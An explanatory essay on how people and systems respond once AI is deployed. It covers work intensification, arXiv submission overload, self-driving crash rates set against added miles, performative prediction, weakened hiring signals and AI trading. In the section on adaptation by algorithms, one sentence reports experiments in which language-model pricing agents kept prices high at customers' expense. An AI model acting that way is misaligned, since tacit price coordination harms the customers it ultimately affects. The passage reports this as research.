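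Economic growth has a larger effect in the same analysis. If AI eventually raises world output by 25 percent, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. The IEA estimates a more modest effect, with growth due to AI adding 1 to 4 percent to world energy demand in 2035. It expects most of that growth in rich countries and in services that need relatively little energy. Both results are model scenarios, and they don't contradict each other because they use different growth assumptions and dates. In both analyses, energy and climate policy matters more than AI.

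### More work at a company that adopted AI

At work, AI mostly reduces the time and effort that tasks take. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, followed a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. The researchers observed the office two days a week, tracked internal communication channels and conducted more than 40 interviews. They found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and extended their work into more hours of the day.

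Much of this looks like induced demand. Product managers and designers began writing code, and people attempted work they would previously have postponed, avoided or outsourced. Prompts take only seconds to write, so employees also sent them during lunch, in meetings and just before leaving their desks. They ran several AI tasks at once and kept checking on them. One engineer who had expected to save time said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

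The extra work also spread to colleagues. Engineers had to correct and finish code that other employees had written with AI, and coach those employees, often through informal messages that a code review would not record. A test of whether AI helps a designer write a working program would count the program as a success and leave out the engineer's time.

Employees then saw how much others were getting done. A faster pace came to seem normal, and they relied on AI more to keep up. This is more than a response to work taking less effort, since even someone who didn't want to do more might feel pressure to match their colleagues.

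Asking people about AI right after they use it could miss how it affects their work overall. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said people felt momentum while prompting and experimenting, but some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work more broadly. Ye called this difference the biggest surprise. *Real-World AI Evaluation* uses a workplace study with matching findings to argue that capability tests alone could lead managers to expect time savings that don't occur.

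This is good evidence that work can expand and of how it does so, but weak evidence of how often that happens. The researchers studied a single company, where employees were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. They describe no comparison group without AI, so it is hard to rule out that business was growing or that managers wanted more work anyway. They also do not estimate how many hours people gained or lost. Some employees enjoyed doing more. The added work is a problem where it leads to exhaustion and mistakes, or where it falls on a colleague who did not choose it.

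### Papers that arrive faster than moderators can check them

Scientists have a similar problem with a shared resource, arXiv, the world's largest server for preprints, which are papers made public before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards before it appears. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris explains that the time it took to write a paper used to limit how many anyone could submit, and that AI has weakened this limit.

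AI makes papers faster to write but not necessarily faster to check. If writing time per paper falls to a fraction c of its former level, and submissions respond with elasticity e, the number of submissions grows by a factor of c^(−e). Moderators' total work grows by the same factor if each paper takes as long to check as before. If writing time halves and the elasticity is only 0.5, authors spend less time writing in total, but moderators have 41 percent more to check. Authors have little reason to take this into account because moderators do the extra work.

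The problem would remain even if papers got better. Suppose authors submit 20,000 papers a month and 80 percent meet the standard. An AI writing tool then raises the share to 90 percent, and submissions double. There are still 4,000 poor papers a month, but moderators must read twice as many papers to find them. Even if every paper met the standard, moderators would still have to check each one. If they can handle 36,000 papers a month and 40,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 4,000 a month. After six months, a new paper waits about 20 days.

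Delays can become serious before submissions exceed capacity, because papers arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. If submissions rise by about a fifth, from 80 to 95 percent of capacity, this ratio rises from 4 to 19, so the average wait becomes nearly five times as long. A small trial of a writing tool would add too few papers to reveal this effect.

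The strain on arXiv seems to come from the quality of submissions as well as their number. According to Gault (2026) at 404 Media, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council said that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. The 40,363 submissions in September also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. To relieve its own moderators, the social science server SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for around three months from November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). Software maintainers face a similar problem when AI finds flaws faster than they can fix them.

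On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4 percent more than in September, but only about 1 percent more per day, because October is a day longer. One month is not enough to judge the cap, since submissions might have risen faster without it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the limit, which applies only to the author who submits a paper. If they do, researchers would be adapting to a cap that was itself arXiv's response to their earlier adaptation.

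Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, which could reflect both the use of AI to write papers and an increase in the number of people studying AI. The monthly totals do not show how much each contributed, but AI writing is probably not the only cause, since submissions were already rising before AI could write papers.

Many of the extra papers may also be worth having. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, argues that researchers with AI tools can now get from one result to the next question in days instead of months. Because people still choose the questions and judge the results, Avasthi considers this real science and argues that a cap based on volunteers' time holds it back. This is a strong objection to treating every additional paper as a burden, but the queue remains because useful papers wait in it too.

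AI could also reduce the work of checking each submission, and Boboris says the cap is meant partly to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* suggests that routine evaluation could become abundant while difficult evaluation stays scarce. If software settled half of all submissions correctly, moderators handling the rest as before could keep up with twice as many papers. At the growth rate of the past two years, submissions would use up that extra capacity by late 2028.

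## Self-driving cars: crash rates per mile and total miles driven

A self-driving car may crash less often per mile than a human driver, but it also makes travel easier, so people may travel more miles. Researchers have measured crashes per mile for driverless taxis on public roads. They have also tried to measure the extra travel in advance by giving households a chauffeur and observing how their travel changed.

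### Crashes per mile

Waymo runs taxis without a human driver in several US cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

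The hardest part was counting crashes the same way for self-driving cars and human drivers. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, including a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 incidents from Waymo and other companies, they kept 22 percent, including doubtful cases. These judgments are subjective, but earlier studies that used insurance claims and other methods also found lower crash rates.

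The result applies only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time. The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, where the human figures include Oakland and other places Waymo did not serve. In Austin the two rates were about the same, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

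Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. This helps explain why injury crashes were 81 percent less common per mile, since an empty car has no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues think it is reasonable to count this as a population-wide benefit, but warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse it. Suppose a fleet has 0.4 injury crashes per million miles with passengers and 0.2 per million empty miles. With one empty mile for every passenger mile, its average is 0.3. With three empty miles for every passenger mile, the average falls to 0.25, but the fleet has two thirds more injury crashes for the same amount of passenger travel.

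In more recent figures, Waymo (2026) reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles to the end of March 2026. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that by September the total was 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This means 841 crashes were prevented only if people would otherwise have driven all those miles themselves. The number also depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. It equals 3.1 crashes avoided per million miles, about twice the entire human rate of injury crashes in the IIHS study. One likely reason is that the IIHS study counted only human crashes reported to the police, whereas Waymo's researchers have added estimates of unreported ones in earlier work.

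### Households with a chauffeur

Most early predictions of extra travel came from surveys about hypothetical cars or from traffic models with built-in assumptions about behavior. Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, tested the effect more directly by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for 60 hours over one week. The chauffeur drove the participant's own car and could run errands in it or drive it home without passengers, much as a self-driving car could. The researchers tracked travel during that week and the weeks before and after.

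Total miles rose by 83 percent and vehicle trips by 58 percent. Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends* reports that Harb had expected miles to rise by 20 or 30 percent. One retiree went from 117 miles a week to 516. She first put this down to the novelty of having a chauffeur, but then said she had taken longer trips she had wanted to take for some time.

*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, larger study in Sacramento. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 34 households had a chauffeur for one week and nine had one for two weeks. The table shows how their travel changed.

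| Change with a chauffeur | All trips | Without empty trips | Only trips with an adult household member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | +60% | +33% | +29% |
| Trips, by any means of transport | +25% | +3% | 0% |
| Trips longer than 20 miles | +75% | +50% | +45% |

The adults in these households made about as many trips as before. The 25 percent increase came almost entirely from the car driving around without them. Miles also rose because people chose more distant destinations and took the car instead of transit. Their transit trips fell by about 70 percent.

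No adult household member was in the car for about 54 percent of the extra miles. The chauffeur was alone for most of these miles and drove friends or children for the rest. Some commuters who had taken transit or cycled now rode to work in the car and sent it home because parking was scarce. Returning home and picking people up made up 78 percent of empty miles, while errands and shopping accounted for far less.

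Empty miles differ from induced trips, which are trips that people would not otherwise have made. For example, a car that drives home from the office adds empty miles without anyone making an extra trip. A retiree's new evening outing is an induced trip even if the car is never empty. A charge on empty driving would discourage empty miles but not necessarily induced trips. Harb and colleagues suggest limiting or charging for empty trips in congested places, with allowances for people who have trouble getting around. One participant who could not drive because of a disability had relied on transit for every trip. The chauffeur halved this person's one-hour commute and made more distant social visits possible.

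### What a chauffeur can and cannot imitate

The chauffeur was free, but households still paid for fuel, parking and tolls, so an extra trip cost them roughly what it would in their own self-driving car. They did not have to buy the technology, although its price would probably affect whether people own such a car more than how often they use it.

Some features of the experiment probably reduced travel. Participants had to book the 60 hours in advance, and many felt awkward about sending a human driver out late at night or on trivial errands. In the exit survey, 70 percent said they would have used a real self-driving car more. The study also excluded households without a car, some of which might benefit most from a self-driving one.

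Other features probably pushed travel up. About a third of participants said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week, though their total travel in the weeks before and after was not significantly different. The increase in miles was 44 percent instead of 60 when trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region were excluded. Six of the nine households with a second week drove less in it than in the first, but single unusual trips explain much of that difference. The sample was also unusual. Only 43 of the 862 households invited completed the study, and two thirds of participants said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars.

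The study was too short and too small to capture two responses. Nobody moves house or changes jobs because of a chauffeur who will leave in a week, but people who own a self-driving car might accept a longer commute, which could push travel above the measured figure. The 43 households were also too few to noticeably slow Sacramento's traffic. If everyone drove 60 percent more, the roads would slow down and some of the new trips would no longer be worth making. The 60 percent figure is therefore better evidence of what the first few owners would do than of what a whole region would do.

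### Empty miles in California's robotaxis

*Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzes monthly figures on driverless robotaxi service that Waymo reported to California's regulator from August 2023 through December 2025. Waymo's cars drove 86 million miles and completed 13.8 million trips. They carried a passenger for about 54 percent of those miles and drove the rest while waiting for a request or heading to a pickup.

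The share of miles driven with passengers was 36 percent in the first month. It rose as the service grew, then leveled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that cars on human-driven services such as Uber and Lyft run more than 40 percent of their miles without passengers, so robotaxis are not much emptier.

How much traffic a robotaxi adds depends on what its passenger would have done without it. If robotaxis carry passengers for 54 percent of their miles, they drive about 1.87 miles for each mile of passenger travel. That is 87 percent more driving than if the passenger had driven the same route in their own car, but only about 12 percent more than if they had taken a human-driven taxi that is empty for 40 percent of its miles. If the passenger would have taken a bus or stayed at home, all of the driving is new.

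The extra miles reduce the safety benefit. If Waymo's crash rate per mile is 0.32 times the human rate, the passenger who gave up driving accounts for 0.32 × 1.87, or 0.60, times as many crashes as before. That is a reduction of 40 percent instead of 68 percent, an offset share of 0.41. For the passenger who switched from a human-driven taxi, the reduction is still about 64 percent. Both results are rough because the crash rate also includes Phoenix and Austin and covers an earlier period.

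### Do models exaggerate the extra miles?

Most predictions for whole cities still come from simulations. Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined about 25 earlier studies and found an average increase of 5.95 percent in vehicle miles. The increase was about 5.3 percent for shared self-driving cars and 6.9 percent for unshared ones, as Lopez (2026) reports in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*. Individual predictions vary much more. *Position* cites a range of 2 to 47 percent for household travel.

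Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, reviews the studies behind that average and objects that researchers model extra vehicle miles traveled (VMT) more than they measure them. Many of the models assume that self-driving cars make travel time less burdensome, which leads almost automatically to a prediction of more travel. Few of the studies use data on how people actually ride in driverless cars. Riggs points out that the share of miles Waymo's cars drive empty has fallen from about 63 to 44 percent since 2023, and argues that researchers should treat fleets as systems that adapt instead of assuming their characteristics are fixed.

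Riggs is right that agreement among models that share an assumption is weak evidence. But the assumption has some support, since people with chauffeurs traveled farther once they no longer had to drive. The falling empty share measures how efficiently Waymo matches cars with passengers, not whether those passengers would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home. A fleet with no empty miles could still add traffic if every ride replaced a bus trip. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know what passengers would have done without the service, which the crash and mileage reports don't record.

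The chauffeur studies and the models also differ less than their figures of 60 and 6 percent suggest, because the chauffeur figure covers only households that had the service, while everyone else's traffic stayed the same. A model of a city can include people who keep driving themselves and can account for roads slowing down as traffic grows.

### Fewer crashes, more traffic

Suppose every driver in a region switched to a self-driving car with Waymo's crash rate and then traveled as much as the Sacramento households did. Relative to today, total crashes would be

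0.32 × 1.60 = 0.51

If miles driven rose by 60 percent, crashes would fall by about half instead of by 68 percent, an offset share of 0.28. Miles would have to rise to 3.1 times their old level to cancel the whole benefit. Even with a crash ratio of 0.40, the unfavorable end of the IIHS study's interval, crashes would fall by 36 percent. But the conclusion depends on the city. With San Francisco's ratio of 0.65, the same increase in miles would leave total crashes about 4 percent higher than before, although that ratio is based on only 25 Waymo crashes.

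This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the two numbers describe different kinds of service. Waymo maintains its own taxis and decides where they operate, while a private owner might neglect repairs or use the car where nobody has measured its safety. The 60 percent comes from people using their own cars, which they can send home at little cost. A robotaxi passenger pays a fare for every ride, which discourages extra trips, and has no reason to care where the taxi goes afterward. The households also added many trips of more than 20 miles, which probably included freeway driving that the crash comparison left out. Heavier traffic might also change the crash rate.

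The margin for error is much smaller for other outcomes. *Position* cites an estimate that self-driving technology reduces a vehicle's operating emissions by 21 percent through better fuel economy. The table applies both the models' average increase in miles and the Sacramento increase to crashes, emissions and traffic. It assumes self-driving cars take up as much road space per mile as other cars.

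| Outcome | Change per mile | Total with 6% more miles | Total with 60% more miles | Extra miles that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 68% fewer | 66% fewer | 49% fewer | 213% |
| Operating emissions | 21% less | 16% less | 26% more | 27% |
| Traffic | none | 6% more | 60% more | no gain to cancel |

Every extra mile driven adds to traffic, even if the crash rate is low, because each car still takes up road space. Self-driving cars might eventually follow one another more closely, so that more of them fit on the same road. For that road to carry 60 percent more miles without more congestion, each car would have to use 37.5 percent less road space per mile.

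Traffic could become a problem long before everyone switches. If drivers responsible for 10 percent of miles switched and then drove 60 percent more, total crashes would fall by about 5 percent and traffic would rise by 6 percent. Mattingly has said that an increase of about this size would be enough to jam key intersections, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). People who had not switched would be somewhat safer, but they would sit in more traffic without traveling any more themselves.

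## How other people and systems respond to a deployed AI

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized economists for predicting the effects of new government policies by assuming that relationships estimated from past data would still hold. People had behaved as they did partly because of the old policy, and a new one could give them reason to behave differently. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that governments could create jobs by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and much of the predicted gain in jobs disappeared.

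The same problem arises with AI because developers train and test systems on data collected before people and other systems began responding to them. People who don't use the system may also respond to it. Employers may read applications differently once applicants write them with AI, competitors may change their prices, and regulators may change their rules. Other algorithms may be retrained on data that the new system has altered.

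### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose an AI system forecasts how many bottles of water the average household will buy before a storm. Without a published forecast, households buy 10. A higher forecast makes people worry about empty shelves, so they buy half a bottle more for each bottle in the forecast:

average purchase = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 10 fits the old data perfectly, but once the developer publishes it, households buy 15. The developer retrains the system on the new data and publishes 15, and households buy 17.5. Each round of retraining halves the error, and the forecasts settle at 20, where households buy exactly the predicted amount. The forecast is then as accurate as it was on the old data, but households are buying twice as much water as before.

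Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence their own targets. They write θ for a model's parameters (in the example, just the forecast) and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The function D is the distribution map. An ordinary test measures a model's average loss, or error, on one fixed distribution. Performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

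PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model would do better. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model, as with the forecast of 20.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ is the loss function's minimum curvature, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope can change as the model or the data change. For squared error in the water example, γ and β are equal, so the response coefficient must have an absolute value below 1. The table shows results for coefficients other than 0.5.

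| Response coefficient | First four forecasts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | settles at about 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | rises by 10 each time |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | rises faster and faster |

When the coefficient exceeds 1, each correction causes a larger error than the one it fixed. In practice, something would eventually stop the rise. For example, if the system could not publish a forecast above 100, retraining with a coefficient of 1.2 would stop at a forecast of 100, and households would buy 130 bottles. That forecast counts as stable because no permitted forecast would be closer to 130. It is still wrong by 30, and people are buying 13 times as much water as before.

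A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. It does in the water example, but Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin in which it doesn't. The same arithmetic can describe a bank whose forecasts affect its borrowers, because the bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk of default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Suppose that 70 percent of risky borrowers default if the bank forecasts 50 percent for all of them, and that each further percentage point in the forecast raises the default rate by 0.2 points. (The rates are unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple.) The stable forecast is 75 percent, and 75 percent of these borrowers then default. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83 percent, even though only 77 percent then default. Overstating the risk makes defaults more common and therefore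 easier to predict, so a bank that optimized for accuracy alone would make its borrowers worse off.

### Retraining when responses are strong or abrupt

Retraining can also fail to settle because people respond abruptly. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Real responses often have such jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a student's actual chance jumps if the prediction falls below it.

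Farina and Perdomo proved that a developer can still reach a form of stability by choosing at random among several models. Their result covers any "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. An even mixture of the models that such an algorithm produces becomes stable, however people respond. In the alternating example, the developer could refit the forecast to all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones. The forecasts would then approach one half from both sides, and about half of the outcomes would be 0 and half would be 1. No single forecast would have done better, but every forecast would still be wrong by about one half.

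The main difficulty is the number of models a developer must release to learn how people respond. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) greatly reduces that number. For a model with d parameters, their method needs roughly d × log(1/δ) deployments, where δ is how much better another model could still do. With 20 parameters and a δ of 0.01, that is about 90 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The earlier method could need about 10,000. Farina and Perdomo also show that if people's responses are weak and smooth enough, the developer can average the mixture of models into one stable model.

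Ninety deployments are still a lot for a large platform, which according to Farina and Perdomo might release only a few dozen models a year. The guarantee also applies to convex losses, which have a single valley, and the losses of large neural networks are generally not convex. Even if they were, billions of parameters would make the number of deployments impractical. The proofs concern relatively simple predictors, such as credit scores. Even for those, the developer finds the stable mixture by releasing models and watching what happens, so the method cannot replace knowing the response before release.

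### Responses by people, institutions and algorithms

Performative prediction uses one function, D, to represent everyone's response. Trivedi and colleagues instead treat the responding individuals, institutions and algorithms as separate actors with their own goals. Among institutions, financial regulators have repeatedly changed their rules in response to algorithmic trading, and tax agencies revise how they select returns for audit as taxpayers learn what the selection algorithms flag.

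Algorithmic adaptation can go wrong even when every system works as designed. Trivedi and colleagues cite research on devices that use less electricity when its price is high. If many devices respond to the same price signal, they switch off together and later back on together, which can create a new peak in demand. A test of one device would show the drop in its electricity use but not the new peak.

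They define the "train-test-deploy gap" as a system's performance on historical data minus its performance once others have adapted. Both are measured by the system's own objective, so the gap is a poor measure of anyone else's welfare. In experiments, agents built on language models have kept prices high. Pricing programs that do this could earn more than a test against fixed competitors predicted, which would make the gap negative while their customers paid more.

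Optimization can be "self-undermining", as Trivedi and colleagues put it, if exploiting a pattern harder provokes stronger responses. Suppose historical data suggest that a trading algorithm can make $1 per share by exploiting a pattern in past prices. In the live market, rivals trade against the pattern, and profit per share falls by 10 cents for every thousand shares the algorithm trades.

| Shares traded | Profit in the historical test | Profit in the live market |
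|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| 5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 8,000 | $8,000 | $1,600 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The test and live results differ at every size, but changes that improve the test result make the live result worse only beyond 5,000 shares. Above that size, a developer who chose the version with the best test result would get one of the worst live results.

Trivedi and colleagues support this claim with a proposition and a sketch of its proof. If other actors' responses hurt the system's performance and are strong enough, they outweigh the direct gain from optimization. This is correct but assumes most of what is in dispute. The proposition doesn't establish how strong responses usually are, and it excludes responses that help the system, such as people learning to phrase their requests more clearly. They also expect more capable systems to provoke stronger responses,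 but this remains a conjecture. It seems plausible for trading, where one side's profit is often another's loss, but less so for a tool that helps people do something they want to do.

The paper's real-world cases show that people and institutions adapt, but not every case shows a gap. For example, people who rely on GPS navigation may get worse at finding their own way, but the GPS directions are as good as before. Search engines are a better example because website owners study how pages are ranked and change their own to rank higher, which makes the ranking less useful. The paper's broadest conclusion, that a superintelligence developed without regard to other actors is unlikely to be cooperative, goes well beyond these cases.

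One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict how others will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a new system creates situations with no historical data, and that people may also respond to the predictions. The water example only partly supports them, because a developer that knew the response coefficient was 0.5 could publish a forecast of 20 on the first day. But the developer could not have learned the coefficient from data collected before anyone had seen a forecast.

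### Cover letters that no longer signal effort

Hiring offers direct evidence that a historical relationship, the one between cover letters and applicants' ability, weakened after AI arrived. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling, employers can use a letter written for a particular job to judge ability if capable applicants find it easier or more worthwhile to put in the time and effort a good one takes. An AI tool that writes good letters for everyone removes that effort, so employers lose their reason to trust the letters.

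Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short letter with their bid. They used a language model to score the letters from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to how well each was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less. After March 2024, the figure was $14.85.

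Employers had good reason to care less about the letters. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose letter was one standard deviation better was about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterward, the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The time workers spent on an application still predicted a good result, but employers can't observe it. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Employers were still paying something for better letters, so they may not have finished adjusting.

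Anyone testing a letter-writing tool on older data would have overestimated how much it helps applicants. Letters written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a difference that large nearly doubled an applicant's odds of being hired before ChatGPT, but raised them by only about a quarter in the later period. Neither estimate accounts for applicants competing for a fixed number of jobs.

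Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the launch of this tool in April 2023, when only workers with certain paid memberships could use it. Access made letters more tailored, especially for workers whose earlier letters had been generic. But the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent. The decline appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had hired recently. Workers who kept writing their own letters also lost some of the benefit of doing so, because employers couldn't tell which letters AI had written.

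Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, which became 22 percent more strongly correlated with callbacks. This probably favors established workers over newcomers, who have no record. Reputation may also be a poor replacement, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the variation in workers' ability.

The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, while wages fell by 5 percent and total hiring by 1.5 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages in the five months after the launch. The results are compatible because the simulation assumes that no letter is informative, while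 AI wrote only about 17 percent of the letters in those months. The actual effect so far is probably smaller than the simulated one.

Other experiments also suggest a partial loss of signal. Columbia Business School reports that generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9 percent. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved applicants' letters but didn't increase interview invitations, because it mostly improved standardized passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. Disclosing AI use might therefore preserve some of the signal, but applicants would have an incentive to hide it.

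### Three stages of adjustment in AI trading

The response to a new system can continue long after its first effects appear. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) separates the stages of this response in a model of a financial market. All investors can see the same public records, and each also has a private clue, such as news of strong orders at a supplier. Better AI extracts more from the public records, so investors' private clues add less to their forecasts and they trade on them less. Prices then reflect less of investors' private information.

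In the main example, 55 percent of investors upgrade to AI that analyzes records from three past periods as well as current economic data. In the first stage, they trade with it while their other inputs are unchanged. In the second, the algorithms stay the same, but the prices they produced become part of the records they analyze. In the third, all investors retrain their algorithms on data from the changed market. The table gives results for each stage, with information in nats, a standard unit, and the value of an upgrade in the model's own units. Shimao does not report every measure for the first stage.

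| Measure | Before the upgrade | First trades | New price history, same algorithms | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of private news in prices | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.07 |
| Information prices give an observer with simple tools | 0.357 | not reported | 0.544 | 0.484 |
| Information prices give an observer with advanced tools | 0.178 | not reported | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| Value of upgrading for one more investor | 0.0233 | not reported | 0.0061 | 0.0102 |

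A study of the first trades would find a loss of private news of about 8 percent, half of the eventual 16 percent. A study that continued until price histories had adjusted would find the same loss, because the algorithms' response to private clues stays fixed until they retrain. It would also overstate the benefit to observers with simple tools, who learn from prices some of what the advanced AI has worked out. Their gain is 52 percent before retraining and 36 percent after it. Later stages can therefore add to an earlier effect or partly reverse it.

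Most of the additional loss of private news comes from investors who did not upgrade. Precision falls to 1.99 when only these investors retrain, but rises slightly, to 2.27, when only the upgraded investors do. A study that followed only investors who adopted the new AI would miss how the others responded.

The last row of the table shows an offset benefit. An investor outside the upgraded group who judged the AI by its value in the old market would expect to gain 0.0233. If that investor upgrades after the others have upgraded and everyone has retrained, the gain is 0.0102, an offset share of 0.56. The gain is smaller because prices already reflect much of the analysis the investor would be paying for.

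This market does settle, but near its final state each round of retraining leaves about 72 percent of the remaining distance, compared with 50 percent in the water example. These results assume that investors forecast as well as their tools allow. When Shimao instead used neural networks trained on limited data, prices again reflected less private news as more investors upgraded, but none of the nine simulated markets had fully settled after twelve rounds of retraining.

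Evidence from real AI systems covers only the first step of the mechanism. Shimao gave two OpenAI models the same financial data on 50 company quarters, along with a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. When the data included past market returns, the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6 percent less in response to the private estimate than GPT-5.2 did. This fits the idea that models that analyze public data better rely less on private information, but neither model was trading, so the experiment could not test the effect on prices.

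## Why results from a small rollout can fail at full scale

A developer who can't predict how people will respond to an AI system can use a staged rollout, widening access in steps and checking the results after each one. This catches problems that benchmarks miss, because early users can change their behavior. But the developer must still use results from a few users to predict what will happen when everyone has the system. Economists have studied this problem for decades, because governments often try a policy on a few thousand people before offering it to a whole country.

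### What a staged rollout assumes

Let Y(d, s, t) be a person's outcome. Here d is 1 if the person has the system and 0 if not, s is the share of people who have it, and t is the time since release. The developer wants to know the effect of full release once everyone has adjusted, at some late time T:

average of Y(1, 1, T) − Y(0, 0, T), over everyone

An early stage measures something else, with a small s and a short t:

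average of Y(1, s, t) over early users − average of Y(0, s, t) over a comparison group

The early result is a reliable guide to full release under three assumptions:

1. One person's outcome does not depend on who else has the system.
2. Early users resemble later ones.
3. People have finished responding by the time of measurement.

Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998) point out in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* that the usual methods for evaluating policies treat them like drugs that affect only the people who take them. That assumption is reasonable for a blood pressure pill, but much less so when people compete for the same jobs, customers or places in a queue.

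### Applicants competing for the same jobs

Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 jobs, so each has a 20 percent chance. Ten of them get an AI tool that raises their hiring rate to 30 percent, so they take three jobs instead of two. The other 90 share the remaining 17 jobs, which lowers their rate to 18.9 percent. A trial that compares the two groups would show a gain of about 11 points. When all 100 applicants have the tool, there are still only 20 jobs, so everyone is back to a 20 percent chance and the gain is zero.

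About one of the 11 points came from a loss in the comparison group, not a gain for the users. This is a spillover, an effect on people who were not given the system. The table shows what happens as the tool spreads, if employers keep favoring its users to the same degree.

| Share with the tool | Users hired | Others hired | Gap | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 30.0 percent | 18.9 percent | 11.1 points | 20 |
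| 50 percent | 24.5 percent | 15.5 percent | 9.1 points | 20 |
| 90 percent | 20.8 percent | 13.1 percent | 7.7 points | 20 |
| 100 percent | 20.0 percent | none left | none | 20 |

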